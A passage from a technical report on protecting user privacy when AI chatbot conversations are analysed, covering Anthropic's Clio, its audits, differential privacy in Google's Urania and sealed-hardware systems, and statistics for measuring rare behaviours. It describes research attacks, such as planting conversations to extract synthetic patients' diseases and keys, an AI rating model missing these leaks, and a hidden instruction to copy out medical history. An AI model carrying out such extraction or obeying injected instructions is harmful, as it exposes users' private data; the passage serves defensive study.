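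The threshold probably contributed little to that result. All 32 surviving clusters contained planted strings, and only two of the clusters with such strings had not leaked to begin with. If the clusters were the same in both runs, the filter must have stopped leaks in at least 30 of them. The task was easy because the filter's patterns covered the planted strings. Mehta notes that such filters miss paraphrases, such as a mention of a developer from a certain town who posted about a startup on a certain day.

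Mehta's figures show that a minimum of 25 conversations cannot by itself keep one person's email address out of a description. The threshold also counted only conversations, so one person could have supplied all 25. The figures do not estimate how often Clio leaks, because Clio does not quote conversations.

### The 2024 audit of 5,000 conversations

Tamkin and colleagues measured how well the layers worked together by applying Claude's 1-to-5 privacy rating at three points in an analysis of 5,000 conversations. About 10% of the raw conversations scored 1 or 2, meaning they contained private information. After the first layer, about 1.5% of the summaries did. Nearly all the final cluster descriptions scored 5, a few scored 4, and none scored lower.

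Tamkin and colleagues also tested the rating on 1,237 examples, and it was 98% accurate in separating acceptable from unacceptable text. They made the unacceptable examples by adding fictional private details, such as names, addresses and financial information, to clean cluster descriptions. The test therefore shows that Claude can detect an address in a description, but it is less informative about subtler clues, such as a combination of age, gender and illness.

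The 1.5% is only a rough estimate, because it corresponds to about 75 of 5,000 summaries, and a 2% error rate in the ratings could produce 100 wrong ones. The absence of failures among the final descriptions also calls for caution, since there were far fewer descriptions than conversations. There would have been about 50 clusters if each held about 100 conversations, as Tamkin and colleagues assumed when estimating costs. Even if 5% of Clio's clusters contained private information, a batch of 50 would include no such clusters about one time in 13. A large analysis can produce thousands of clusters, so a failure rate too low to notice in this test could still expose someone.

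A more basic limitation is that the test used the same kind of rating as Clio's final layer. If Claude cannot detect a certain kind of private detail, Clio will publish it and the test will count it as safe. Finding such details requires having a person try to identify users from the results, or using a different method to do so.

### Whom the protections are meant to stop

In August 2026 Anthropic published a threat model, which sets out who might attack a system and what they would know and want. It covers data that Anthropic shares with outside researchers, but not the company's internal use of Clio or the security of its computers. The shared data is meant to be anonymous as draft European guidelines define it. No combination of attributes should be unique to one person, nobody should be able to match the data to other records about the same person, and the data should not support a specific,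 meaningful conclusion about any individual.

Anthropic takes its assumed adversary from guidance by the UK's data protection regulator, which describes a "motivated intruder", a competent person who wants to identify a user and will consult any public source to do it. Anthropic assumes that the intruder also has the most capable AI models available, all the research data it has published, and full knowledge of how Clio works, including the questions in each study, the number of conversations and the length of the period they came from. The intruder can search social media and public records but has no private knowledge that a member of the public could not reasonably obtain, so a former partner who remembers what a user was worried about last spring could know more than the assumed intruder.

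Four outcomes count as harm. The intruder might link a named person to something they discussed with Claude, such as a bankruptcy, or work out a sensitive fact about an identifiable person, such as a serious illness. The intruder might also learn something sensitive about the members of a small, recognizable group, or link an identifiable organization to a private activity, such as an unannounced product. Learning a fact about a large population does not count as harm. For example, a cluster showing that some Claude users are looking for work exposes no one, because millions of people are looking for work.

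An attack can succeed without identifying a specific person. Anthropic considers it much worse for an attacker to narrow a cluster about ending a romantic relationship to 20 real people than to do the same for a cluster about swimming. That makes sense, but it means no fixed minimum cluster size can be right for every subject.

The assumption that intruders have capable AI models is well founded. In December 2025, Anthropic released 1,250 anonymized interviews with professionals about their use of AI. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, used widely available models with web search and only a few ordinary prompts on 24 of the interviews with scientists. Li linked six to specific scientific works, in some cases identifying the interviewee. *AgentDoxx* (2026) extended the test to all 1,250 interviews and found 43 matches (3.4%) that passed several rounds of checking. The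 dataset does not record who the interviewees were, so the number of correct matches is unknown.

Those were whole interviews, each containing many small facts about one person. A cluster description mixes facts from many people and keeps only a few of them, so an intruder has much less to search for. The interviews are a good reason to aggregate conversations instead of just removing names, but they are weak evidence that anyone could identify a person from Clio's clusters.

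The threat model also depends on how Anthropic draws its samples. Each study uses its own random sample and time period, so Anthropic considers combining several studies an ineffective way to identify someone. It says it would reconsider if it ran several studies on the same sample or supported research that follows users over time. Detecting cumulative influence would require following users over time.

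### The Imperial College London audit

Anthropic gave the threat model and a set of clusters to specialists at Imperial College London's AI Security and Privacy Lab, who had two weeks to identify users or violate the threat model in some other way. The clusters came from three outside studies of about 250,000 conversations each. Anthropic also provided $1,000 in Claude credit and offered more if needed. According to Anthropic, the specialists could not identify anyone and found no violation.

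One cluster was linked with high confidence to a popular open-source software project. When many unrelated people use the same tool, their conversations can share phrases particular to it, and Claude may carry those phrases into the cluster's description. The link did not violate the threat model because it did not connect the project's use to any identifiable person, small group or organization. But it shows that distinctive wording can pass through every layer of protection, including the instruction to leave out proper nouns.

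Revealing a company's private internal tool would be more serious. Anthropic thinks this is very unlikely, because many unrelated users would need to have the tool and the studies excluded business customers. It still plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster, so that only an extremely common tool could appear, if any did. It also plans to change how Claude writes descriptions and to test future releases against the Imperial team's linking method before publishing them. Higher minimums would hide a larger number of rare activities, including some that researchers might want to study.

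The audit is stronger evidence than the 2024 test in two respects, because the people trying to identify users came from outside Anthropic and worked with the results of real studies. But Anthropic's staff had already read every cluster in those results and had altered or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of them in each study, for reasons that included privacy, poor quality and instructions for evading safeguards. This human review is not one of Clio's four layers, so the audit tested Clio and the review together. The specialists also worked only from published material, so the audit doesn't show what someone could learn by interfering with the data before Clio analyzed it.

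### Conversations planted by an attacker

Annamalai and colleagues tested that possibility on a local copy of Clio, without attacking Anthropic's service or any real user. Each target was a synthetic patient whose invented medical conversation was placed among 1,000 real ones from WildChat. When the researchers planted additional conversations, the copy's cluster descriptions revealed the diseases of some of these patients.

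The attack was tested on 100 patients using each of four families of AI models. The attacker knew the patient's age, gender and either one or five symptoms, and had a list of possible diseases. With one symptom and without seeing any clusters, the attacker guessed the disease correctly 22% of the time.

| Models running the copy | Correct when the attacker always answered (one symptom) | Answered only when confident (one symptom) | Answered only when confident (five symptoms) |
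|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 81% | 65% | 77% |
| Gemma | 44% | 19% | 37% |
| Llama | 42% | 20% | 23% |
| Claude | 39% | 17% | 26% |

The confident answers matter most because they were almost never wrong, so an attacker could be nearly certain of them. Across all four model families, they included one mistake when the attacker knew one symptom and none when the attacker knew five. The Claude models, for which Anthropic had written the prompts, protected patients best against an attacker who knew one symptom, but they exposed about one patient in four to an attacker who knew five, slightly more than the Llama models did.

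Larger samples protected the patients better. With Claude models and an attacker who knew five symptoms, the share of patients whose disease the attacker could extract fell from 26% among 1,000 conversations to 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. The 2% figure is imprecise because it represents two patients out of 100. Each attempt targeted one patient about whom the attacker already knew a good deal, so the figure does not mean that one attack on a sample of 100,000 would expose 2,000 people. Annamalai and colleagues argue that even a few certain exposures are a serious breach, because privacy has to hold for unusual users as well as typical ones.

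The main experiments left out Clio's final audit, which the researchers tested separately. They took the 163 clusters, across the four families, from which an attacker who knew five symptoms had confidently extracted a disease, and asked AI models to rate them with Clio's prompt. No model flagged any of the clusters, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is stronger than the models Clio used in 2024. More than half received a perfect 5. The models' stated reasons were that the descriptions contained no names or places, that age and gender were common information, and that the symptoms were generic. Each point is reasonable, but the combined details were enough for someone who knew the patient to recognize them. The 98% accuracy from 2024 evidently does not extend to this kind of case.

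Human reviewers might have noticed something odd in those clusters, so the researchers also tried a less conspicuous version of the attack. With Claude models, it still extracted the disease for 25% of patients. To judge how conspicuous this version was, the researchers checked whether the descriptions mentioned a patient's age, gender or symptoms, and about 15% did. They did not test whether reviewers like Anthropic's would notice it.

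In a smaller test with Claude models, the researchers also extracted secret software keys from 56 of 100 invented programming conversations. The user in each conversation had insisted that the key appear exactly as written, which probably made it more likely to survive in the summary.

A post on the privacy blog *Ted is writing things* calls the study a clever new take on an old attack. The blogger had not commented publicly on Clio's approach before, partly because nobody had demonstrated a real-world risk. Annamalai and colleagues likewise place Clio in a long line of systems that combined sampling, aggregation and suppression and seemed private until researchers broke them.

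### Would such an attack be practical?

Annamalai and colleagues reported the problem to Anthropic before publishing. They say the company acknowledged the overall risk from this kind of attack, commented on how feasible it was, and said it was exploring better filtering of summaries and descriptions and tighter limits on access to Clio.

In the 2026 threat model, Anthropic says that planting conversations is possible but would take far more effort than the reward justifies. The company announces a study's sampling period only afterward, so an outsider would not know when to act or what the researchers were studying. The planted conversations would also have to be picked at random from a very large volume of traffic, form a tight enough cluster to pass the thresholds, and get past both automated and human review.

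Sampling is probably the greatest of these obstacles. In the experiments, the copy of Clio always analyzed the patient's conversation and the planted ones. If Clio instead sampled one conversation in a thousand, an attacker would have to plant a thousand for each one that Clio analyzed, and a target who had discussed the illness once would have only a 0.1% chance of being in the sample. The attack would then usually fail even without the privacy layers.

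Annamalai and colleagues answer that Anthropic's plan to give more outside researchers access weakens this argument. A dishonest researcher, or an acquaintance of one, could know a study's design in advance and have a reason to plant conversations. Anthropic's threat model includes a malicious researcher, but only one who tries to misuse a study's design. Anthropic points out that its staff review each design and first run it on WildChat, where they would see what the questions produce. That trial run would not reveal conversations planted during the real study. Annamalai and colleagues say Clio's privacy would then depend mainly on how impractical it is to insert many conversations, potentially millions. They cite Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse as evidence that malicious actors routinely operate at this scale.

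This answer is persuasive about what the Imperial audit left untested, but less so about the danger to a typical user. Someone who knows a study's design still can't force a particular person's conversation into the sample, however many conversations they plant. The risk is greater for a user who discusses the same illness with Claude every week, because each conversation is another chance to be included. It is also greater in studies that sample most of the conversations about a narrow subject.

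Annamalai and colleagues also doubt that better filters will be enough, because an attacker can adapt to them. They think an audit is most informative when it assumes a stronger attacker than the most likely one. Anthropic could run such an audit without endangering anyone by letting outside testers plant conversations during a real study and target only accounts they had created themselves.

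## Protecting users with mathematical guarantees and sealed hardware

Clio's filters can remove only the private details they recognize, and an attacker could plant conversations that get a patient's illness past them. Differential privacy instead sets a mathematical limit on how much one record can change the published results, whatever the record contains and whatever an attacker already knows. Google has built two monitoring systems that use it. Urania produces clusters like Clio's, and the second system also processes the data in sealed hardware so that Google itself cannot read it.

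### Adding noise to a count

Suppose an analyst counts the sampled conversations in which the assistant suggested a pun on "bean". The true count is 41, including the Ludlow woman's conversation. If the analyst published that number, an attacker who had planted the other 40 conversations could subtract them and learn that she was in the sample and got a pun.

The analyst can prevent this by adding a random whole number to the count before publishing it. *Urania* uses discrete Laplace noise, which makes large changes exponentially less likely than small ones:

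P(noise = x) = (1 − e^(−ε)) / (1 + e^(−ε)) · e^(−ε|x|)

A smaller ε spreads the noise more widely. With ε = 1, these are the chances of publishing each count:

| Published count | With her conversation (true count 41) | Without it (true count 40) |
|---|---|---|
| 39 | 6.3% | 17.0% |
| 40 | 17.0% | 46.2% |
| 41 | 46.2% | 17.0% |
| 42 | 17.0% | 6.3% |

In each row, one probability is e, or about 2.7, times the other. An attacker who thought it 50% likely that her conversation was there could become at most 73% sure after seeing the count. The formal definition extends this limit to any kind of result. A procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every two datasets D and D′ that differ by one record and every set of possible results E,

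Pr[M(D) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ E] + δ

The number ε is called the privacy budget. With ε = 0.1 the same attacker could become at most 52.5% sure, and with ε = 5 more than 99% sure, so a claim of differential privacy means little without the value of ε. With ε = 1, the noise is between −3 and 3 about 97% of the time, whether the true count is 4 or 40,000. It therefore has almost no effect on the results for large groups but can make small groups undetectable.

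The other number, δ, allows a small chance that the limit fails. Analysts need it when the categories come from the data. If a word appears in only one conversation, publishing the word proves that the conversation was in the sample, no matter how much noise is added to the count. When Urania draws words from the data, it therefore keeps only those whose noisy count exceeds a threshold. For ε = 1 and δ = one in a million, its formula gives a threshold of 14. The noise is also capped at 14, so a word from a single conversation would pass the threshold about once in 2.6 million attempts. If each conversation can contribute five words, the same guarantee requires a threshold of 66.

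### One conversation or one person

The "record" in the definition can be one conversation or all of one person's conversations, and protecting all of them is much harder. Urania protects each conversation separately. If ε is 0.1 for each conversation and the woman has 30 about her café, the limit for all 30 together is 3, which would let the attacker go from 50% to 95% sure. Razeghi (2026), in *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation*, points out that Urania therefore has no fixed limit per person, and someone who uses the assistant more has less protection. *Urania* leaves protecting all of a person's conversations together to future work.

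Razeghi's own system, DP-SPIN, sets a fixed limit by clipping. It adds up everything a user contributes to the counts and scales the total down if it exceeds a maximum. With a maximum of 1, each of the woman's 30 conversations would count as a thirtieth of a conversation. Razeghi tested this on Amazon and Yelp reviews. When the system added noise to the total for every theme and then picked the top ten, those ten had nearly as much weight as the true top ten. Clipping may lose more useful information with an assistant that people use every day, because it gives the least weight per conversation to the heaviest users, who are probably the most exposed to cumulative influence.

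Repeated releases also use up the budget. If two analyses of the same data have budgets ε₁ and ε₂, the limit for an attacker who combines them is ε₁ + ε₂. Suppose a company publishes a report every month with ε = 0.5, and each report covers only that month's conversations. Each conversation appears in only one report, so its limit stays at 0.5. But for someone who has one conversation every month, the total reaches 6 after a year, enough to make the attacker more than 99% sure. To follow the same people over time with a fixed budget, the company would have to publish less often or add more noise.

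### How Urania builds its clusters

Urania starts much like Clio. A language model summarizes each conversation in at most 20 words, and another model turns the summary into an embedding. Urania adds the noise in the next three steps.

The first is clustering. In ordinary k-means, one unusual conversation can pull a cluster's center toward itself. Urania uses a private version that limits any one conversation's influence on the centers, with a privacy loss of ε_c and a failure allowance of δ_c. Urania then assigns each conversation to its nearest center but never publishes these assignments.

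Urania next counts the conversations in each cluster, adds noise using a privacy budget of ε_size, and drops clusters whose noisy count is too low. An empty cluster occasionally passes because of the noise. Urania gives it random keywords, so a published cluster might not describe any conversations.

In the third step, a language model reads the summaries of a sample of conversations from each cluster and picks up to five keywords per conversation from a fixed list of about 200. Urania counts how often each keyword occurs in the cluster, adds noise to the counts with a budget of ε_hist, and keeps the most frequent keywords. The café conversation might contribute "small business" and "marketing", but it could contribute "Ludlow" or "Bean There" only if those were on the list. Finally, a language model uses only the remaining keywords to write a name and a two-sentence description for each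 cluster.

The whole process has a privacy budget of ε_c + ε_hist + ε_size. The attacker sees noisy versions of the cluster centers, keywords and sizes. Each can multiply the attacker's odds by at most e raised to its own budget, and multiplying the three factors adds the exponents. The number of clusters does not affect this total, because each conversation belongs to only one cluster and can affect only that cluster's keywords. Writing the descriptions uses none of the budget, because a calculation that uses only protected results cannot reveal more than they do. If the keyword list comes from the same conversations, however, making the list requires its own budget.

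This is also why the guarantee does not depend on the language model working correctly. A user could hide an instruction in a conversation telling the model to copy out someone's medical history. At worst, the model would pick five wrong keywords from the list, and the model that writes the description never receives the conversation. Differential privacy limits leaks but does not rule them out, and a large ε limits them very little, so *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use* (Knop and Liu, 2025) slightly overstates the protection when it concludes that the model cannot reveal sensitive data. Differential privacy also does not protect secrets that many conversations share. If 500 employees discussed an unannounced product and the keyword list came from the data, the product's name could pass the threshold.

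### What the noise cost in tests

The researchers compared Urania with their simplified copy of Clio on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public dataset of chatbot conversations, with Gemini 2.0 Flash as the language model. The totals below include a budget of 1 for cluster sizes and 1 for making the keyword list.

| ε_c and ε_hist | Total ε | Share of the Clio copy's topics that Urania covered | How often an AI judge preferred Urania's summary |
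|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 5 | 17 | 72% | 62% |
| 8 and 4 | 14 | 46% | 65% |
| 4 and 2 | 8 | 27% | 69% |
| 2 and 1 | 5 | 8% | 64% |

Without any noise, Urania covered 91% of the topics. Even the strictest setting, which the researchers call high privacy, has a total ε of 5, which could raise an attacker's confidence from 50% to more than 99%. At that setting, the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300. The researchers mainly blame the private clustering, which finds fewer centers as the privacy budget shrinks and puts some of them far from any conversation. Noise also distorts the keyword counts. If ε_hist = 1 is shared among five keywords per conversation, and the list has 200 keywords that nobody in a cluster used, at least one of those 200 would usually get a noisy count above 20.

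The AI judge's preference for Urania is surprising, and the researchers suggest that common keywords make summaries more focused. But when the judge scored the summaries one at a time, both systems averaged below 1.4 out of 5, so it was choosing between two poor descriptions. Urania also lost details. When one user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, the Clio copy put the conversation under "Russian Language Support and Communication", while Urania put it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology", probably because "Russian" was not on the keyword list. The researchers suspect that human judges would have noticed such losses more than the AI judge did.

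Knop and Liu also tested whether an attacker could tell if a sensitive conversation was in the data. Each of 200 runs used about 100 invented conversations, and half the runs included one about a health problem. The attacker checked how closely any published summary resembled that conversation, and scored 0.58 against the Clio copy and 0.53 against Urania, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Knop and Liu call this significantly stronger protection, but with 100 runs of each kind, chance alone typically moves such a score by about 0.04. The test also used ε = 21, which would allow the attacker's odds to grow more than a billionfold. The proof is a better argument for Urania than this test, but only when ε is small.

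### Urania on millions of Gemini conversations

Google has since used Urania with a far smaller privacy budget. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM image generation*, Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) analyzed 2.1 million conversations in which people asked Google's Gemini assistant to make or edit images. The total ε was at most 0.04 per conversation, with δ = 0, so an attacker who was 50% sure that a conversation was in the data could become at most about 51% sure. Even so, many of the roughly 800 clusters had specific names, such as one for pictures of people crying with celebrities in convenience stores at night.

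Large clusters and random sampling probably made this possible. The clusters averaged about 2,500 conversations, so the noise mattered less. Because the sample was random, an attacker who does not know whether a conversation was included learns less from the results. If each conversation had a 1% chance of selection, for example, an analysis with ε = 1.6 on the sample would have an ε of only about 0.04 for the full set of conversations.

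This is good evidence that a strict budget can leave room for detail when there is enough data. It does not show how much the analysis missed, because there was no version without noise to compare it with. Tucker-Ray and colleagues could not check the classifications against the conversations, and they describe the results as directional. For recreational images, they kept only clusters that matched trends they had found in the press, on social media or in blog posts. The published viral clusters therefore could not reveal a trend that nobody had noticed, although differential privacy did not require this filter.

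### Keeping the conversations from the company

Noise protects people from anyone who reads the results, but not from the company that holds the conversations, whose staff might read them or run an analysis without noise. Google's provably private insights system addresses this with trusted execution environments, sealed hardware that runs approved code on data its operator cannot read. The processor encrypts the program's memory and can issue a signed proof of which program is running. The system also adds noise, because a program on sealed hardware could still expose the woman in Ludlow by publishing an exact count of 41.

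*Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes how data moves through Google's system. A phone encrypts the data before uploading it and attaches a policy that lists the programs allowed to process it, the values of ε and δ, and how many times the data may contribute to a result. A key service, which also runs in sealed hardware, gives the decryption keys only to programs that the policy allows. Before uploading, the phone checks that a public log contains both the policy and the key service's software, so Google cannot secretly give one user different rules from everyone else. The code is open source, so anyone can compile it and compare the result with the log.

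The key service also tracks which data an analysis has already used. It keeps this record in the same memory as the keys, so Google could not restart the service to reset the budget without also destroying the keys.

Inside the sealed hardware, a language model answers a question about each upload, such as what topic it covers or whether the user is frustrated. It starts afresh for each upload, so nothing carries over between users. Another program totals the answers, adds noise and releases the results. The policy does not fix the question, so an analyst can change it freely, and outsiders can use the policy to check how Google protects the answers but not what it asked. Even if an analyst designed a question to single out one person, the noise would hide the resulting count of one.

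Even the system's settings can leak information. To decide how much noise to add, the system needs a limit on how many categories one upload can count toward, which it can base on the 83rd percentile of categories per upload. Cheu and colleagues explain how an attacker could use an exact percentile to learn whether Alice's upload falls into one category or two. The attacker adds 82 fake uploads that each fall into one category and 17 that each fall into two. When the 100 values are sorted, the 83rd equals Alice's. To prevent this, the system also adds noise to the percentile, which it calculates from a random part of the data that it leaves out of the final counts.

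### Sorting transcripts from Recorder

Google uses the system in Recorder, a Pixel phone app that records and transcribes speech. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) explains that the system analyzes some of the transcripts of users who have turned on a setting called "Improve for everyone". A small open model, Gemma 3 4B, sorts the transcripts into topics such as reminders and business meetings, and the system publishes the noisy totals with ε = 1. A model in the sealed hardware can also grade Recorder's summaries, so developers can measure their accuracy without reading anyone's transcripts.

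Lagzdin and Ramage describe the guarantee as applying to each user, but Cheu and colleagues say the system protects each upload. These guarantees are the same only if each user contributes one upload to an analysis, so anyone who wants to protect each user has to schedule uploads carefully.

The system is still limited in scale. In a June 2026 talk, *Towards Provably Private Insights into GenAI Use*, Tandon reported that it ran only on ordinary processors, still used the 4-billion-parameter model, and handled up to roughly 100,000 inputs in a batch. Speed and memory limits made it hard to use models with more than 20 billion parameters. Google planned to add graphics chips and private clustering like Urania's, but at the time the system could only count answers to an analyst's questions.

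### Weaknesses in sealed hardware

Users of such a system have to trust the hardware's maker as well as the published code. Cheu and colleagues assume the maker does not cooperate with Google against users. They also say the system does not yet protect against side channels, which are indirect clues such as the length of an encrypted message, how long a program takes, or the order in which it reads memory. The system is meant to delete uploads after a set time, but outsiders cannot verify that it does.

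In *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*, Gascón and Raykova (2026) write that researchers regularly find new side channels and will probably find more. Google has therefore developed a second layer of protection for SafetyCore, an Android service that helps protect users from unwanted content. Phones encrypt their numbers in a way that lets a server add them up without decrypting any of them, even inside the sealed hardware. The server can decrypt only the total, after noise is added, so an attacker who broke into the hardware would still not see any individual's data.

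This layer would be hard to use for conversations, because a language model on the server cannot read encrypted text. Each phone would have to classify its own conversations and send only the answers. Cheu and colleagues note that models small enough to fit on a phone limit the quality of these answers and can slow the phone down. For now, analyzing long conversations with a capable model means relying on the hardware to keep them secret.

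### Known questions and unexpected topics

Differential privacy adds little error to a count of something chosen in advance. Suppose an analyst counts how many of 100,000 café conversations contain a bean pun, and 30% do. With ε = 0.1, the added noise typically changes the count by about 14, or 0.014 percentage points. Sampling variation typically changes the percentage by about 0.14 points, ten times as much.

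Discovering something unexpected is harder. In an example from Tandon's talk, the system publishes counts for reminders and business meetings but withholds a rare label, "alien encounter". In *SHIP*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) note that private discovery can miss uncommon categories, especially when an analysis divides its privacy budget among many questions and levels of detail. By their formula, an analysis with seven questions and three levels would need about 4.6 times as much noise at each step as one with a single question and level.

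Their system, SHIP, prompts a language model to suggest categories that the noise may have hidden, then sorts the conversations again. On WildChat, an AI agent that saw only the published results was on average 12.7 percentage points more accurate at answering factual questions about the data with SHIP than with the best alternative. But the model suggests categories from its general knowledge, so it is more likely to restore an ordinary topic than a surprising one.

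Cohen and colleagues describe a similar limit for Calliope, which adds noise to keyword counts and avoids private clustering. As its privacy budget shrinks, it finds fewer and broader topics, whereas Urania's clusters become somewhat random. Even with no usable keywords, the model would still propose a sensible list of topics, so an analyst would need the noisy counts to tell whether anyone had discussed them.

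Rarity should be less of a problem for detecting homogenization. If thousands of café owners get bean puns, "bean" will easily exceed a threshold of 66, as long as the keywords come from the assistant's answers and no fixed list excludes the word. Razeghi prefers a fixed list of concepts, which, like Clio's categorical facets, keeps totals comparable across analyses. But a fixed list cannot include an effect that nobody has thought of. One compromise would be to occasionally use part of the budget to find new concepts and use the rest to count a stable list.

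Cumulative influence is a bigger problem for both of Google's systems. Tucker-Ray and colleagues could not tell whether a user came back for another conversation, and the Recorder system treats each upload separately. Cheu and colleagues plan to add an encrypted identifier so that sealed programs can combine one user's uploads from a set period, such as a week, without showing the identifier to Google. In principle, such a program could calculate how each person's conversations had changed and release only a noisy summary of the changes, so analysts would not get a record of each user. But the data would have to stay in the sealed system, under the same identifier, for as long as the influence took to build up. The current design deletes uploads after a set time, and the planned one would let identifiers change periodically.

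## Estimating how common an effect is and whether it is growing

To find out whether bean puns are spreading, an analyst compares their prevalence (the share of conversations that contain one) this month with their prevalence a year ago. Clio's clusters can change from one run to the next, so the analyst needs to use a categorical facet instead and classify both sets of conversations with the same model and prompt.

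### OpenAI's record of ChatGPT use

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest published series of this kind, based on a random sample of messages that adults sent on consumer plans between May 2024 and June 2025. The sample contained 1.58 million messages from more than 1.1 million conversations, according to *What ChatGPT Users Want*, a summary from DeepLearning.AI. Six of the paper's seven authors worked at OpenAI.

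Software first removed personal details. A language model then labeled each message, with up to ten earlier messages from the conversation as context. Following fixed prompts, it classified whether the message was part of someone's job, which of 24 topics it concerned, and whether the user was asking for information, getting ChatGPT to do something, or just expressing a view or feeling. The researchers saw only the labels. To compare people with different jobs and levels of education, they used a separate system. According to United Nations University, this system ran only approved queries and returned results only for groups of at least 100 users.

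Chatterji and colleagues could not read the messages, so they checked the classifier on WildChat. According to Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a blog post about the study, this check covered 149 conversations, and the people labeling them often disagreed. A check of that size can catch a badly worded prompt, but it reveals little about how a classifier handles something that happens once in a thousand conversations.

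Messages unrelated to work rose from 53% of the total to more than 70% in about a year, because they grew eightfold while work messages grew 3.4-fold. If the sample was spread evenly across months, the sampling error in each monthly share would typically be about 0.15 percentage points, which is too small to explain the rise.

OpenAI has continued the series in a public dataset called Signals, which samples 100,000 messages a month. *Signals individual data* (2026), updated in October, extends the series to September 2026. Signals keeps the prompts from the 2025 study but draws every message with equal probability, whereas the study first sampled conversations and then picked a message from each. Long conversations therefore count for more in Signals, and OpenAI acknowledges in *Download data and methodology* that some shares differ as a result. Anyone who joined the two series could mistake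 that difference for a trend. Signals applies the new method to every month since July 2024, so comparisons within it avoid this problem.

OpenAI also adds noise to the published figures, with ε = 2 per message rather than per person. One message can count toward 21 of the tables, and each additional table requires more noise. Still, if OpenAI draws its samples from the nearly 80 billion messages people were sending each month by mid-2025, the formula it publishes with the data implies that noise typically changes a count by only two or three messages. Sampling limits precision more. A behavior present in 0.05% of messages would appear about 50 times in a month's sample, and chance would typically change that count by seven.

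### When most flags are false

Rare behaviors also make a classifier's mistakes matter more. Its sensitivity is the share of true cases that it flags, and its specificity is the share of other conversations that it correctly leaves unflagged. If π is the true prevalence, then

observed rate = sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)

Suppose users hand all their decisions to the assistant in 0.05% of conversations, and a classifier for this behavior has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%. A million conversations contain 500 true cases, of which the classifier flags 450. It also flags about 1,000 of the other 999,500 conversations, so about 69% of its flags are false. The first row of this table shows that case, and the other rows show the effect of changing the behavior or the classifier.

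| Situation | True rate | Specificity | Observed rate | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.05% | 99.9% | 0.145% | 69% |
| The behavior doubles | 0.10% | 99.9% | 0.190% | 53% |
| The classifier gets slightly worse | 0.05% | 99.8% | 0.245% | 82% |

The observed rate rises by only 31% when the behavior doubles, but by 69% when specificity falls by a tenth of a percentage point and the behavior stays the same. An analyst who changed the model or the prompt partway through a series could easily produce a false trend larger than a real one.

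With a fixed classifier, most of the error cancels out when two observed rates are compared. As long as sensitivity and specificity stay constant, the difference between the observed rates is the true difference multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1), which is 0.899 here. The analyst would recover about 90% of the absolute change without correcting anything. But a fixed classifier's error rates can still change as the conversations change. If more people start writing in Hindi or pasting in long documents, the same prompt may produce more mistakes.

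A company will also have to replace the classifier eventually, for example when it retires the model. It can then run the old and new classifiers on the same months to measure the difference, or relabel the whole series. Relabeling requires keeping old conversations, and not all of them will still be available. Signals leaves out conversations that users have deleted and accounts that are closed or banned, so relabeling 2024 conversations in 2027 would cover only those that remained.

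An analyst who knows the error rates can solve the formula for the true rate:

π = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For an observed rate of 0.145%, this gives the true rate of 0.05%. But the specificity has to be known very precisely. If it were 99.855% instead of 99.9%, false flags alone would produce the observed rate, and the true rate would be zero. Estimating the specificity to within about 0.01 percentage points would take roughly 100,000 hand-labeled conversations. Finding no false flags in 149 conversations would still be compatible with a specificity of 98%.

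Reading a sample of the flagged conversations takes much less work. If reviewers read 400 of them and find that 31% are genuine, the estimated prevalence is 0.145% × 0.31 / 0.9, or 0.05%, and sampling error in the review would typically shift that estimate by 7% or 8% of its value. But these are the conversations that users might least want a stranger to read. A company could ask those users for permission, although the people who agree may differ from those who refuse. Reviewing flagged conversations also does not reveal the sensitivity, because the missed cases are scattered among nearly a million unflagged conversations.

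### How many conversations a trend requires

Even a perfect classifier leaves sampling error. At a rate of 0.076%, which Sharma and colleagues found for conversations with severe potential to distort a user's view of reality, a sample of 250,000 conversations contains about 190 cases. An analyst comparing two such samples would usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real change, at the conventional 5% significance level. For a rare behavior with prevalence p and samples of n conversations each, the smallest relative change that meets this standard is about

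2.8 × √(2 / (n × p)) = 2.8 × √(2 / 190) ≈ 29%

The comparison would detect a 20% rise only about half the time, and a 10% rise about one time in six. Detecting a 10% rise reliably would take about 2.1 million conversations per sample. At Clio's 2024 prices, processing each sample would have cost about $1,000, so a company could afford this more easily than an outside researcher who depends on the samples the company provides.

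False flags make changes harder to detect. At a true rate of 0.05%, an analyst comparing two samples of 250,000 could reliably detect a change of about 35% with a perfect classifier, but only one of about 67% with the imperfect classifier from the table. An analyst looking for a slow trend can also use the months in between. With 12 monthly samples of 250,000 and a perfect classifier, fitting a straight line would reliably detect a steady increase of about 19% from the first month to the last, starting from a rate of 0.076%.

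These calculations assume that every case comes from a different person. If 38 people each supplied five of the 190 cases, and each person's cases always occurred together, the sample would contain only as much information as 38 independent cases. The smallest reliable change between two samples would then be 64%. An analyst can't tell which situation applies if the privacy system counts conversations but not users.

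For *How People Use ChatGPT*, an independent study with the same main title as OpenAI's, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) collected 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They estimated uncertainty by resampling whole users instead of single conversations. They also corrected for the number of comparisons, because testing 100 unchanging behaviors at the 5% level should produce about five false alarms. Several differences between men's and women's topics looked significant on their own, but none of those based on OpenAI's categories remained significant after the correction.

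### Trends without a change in anyone's behavior

Even a real, well-measured trend may come from a change in who uses the assistant. Suppose 0.04% of early adopters' conversations show dependence on the assistant, compared with 0.12% of newer users'. If newer users' share of all conversations grows from 20% to 50%, the overall rate rises from 0.056% to 0.080%, a 43% increase, although neither group's rate has changed.

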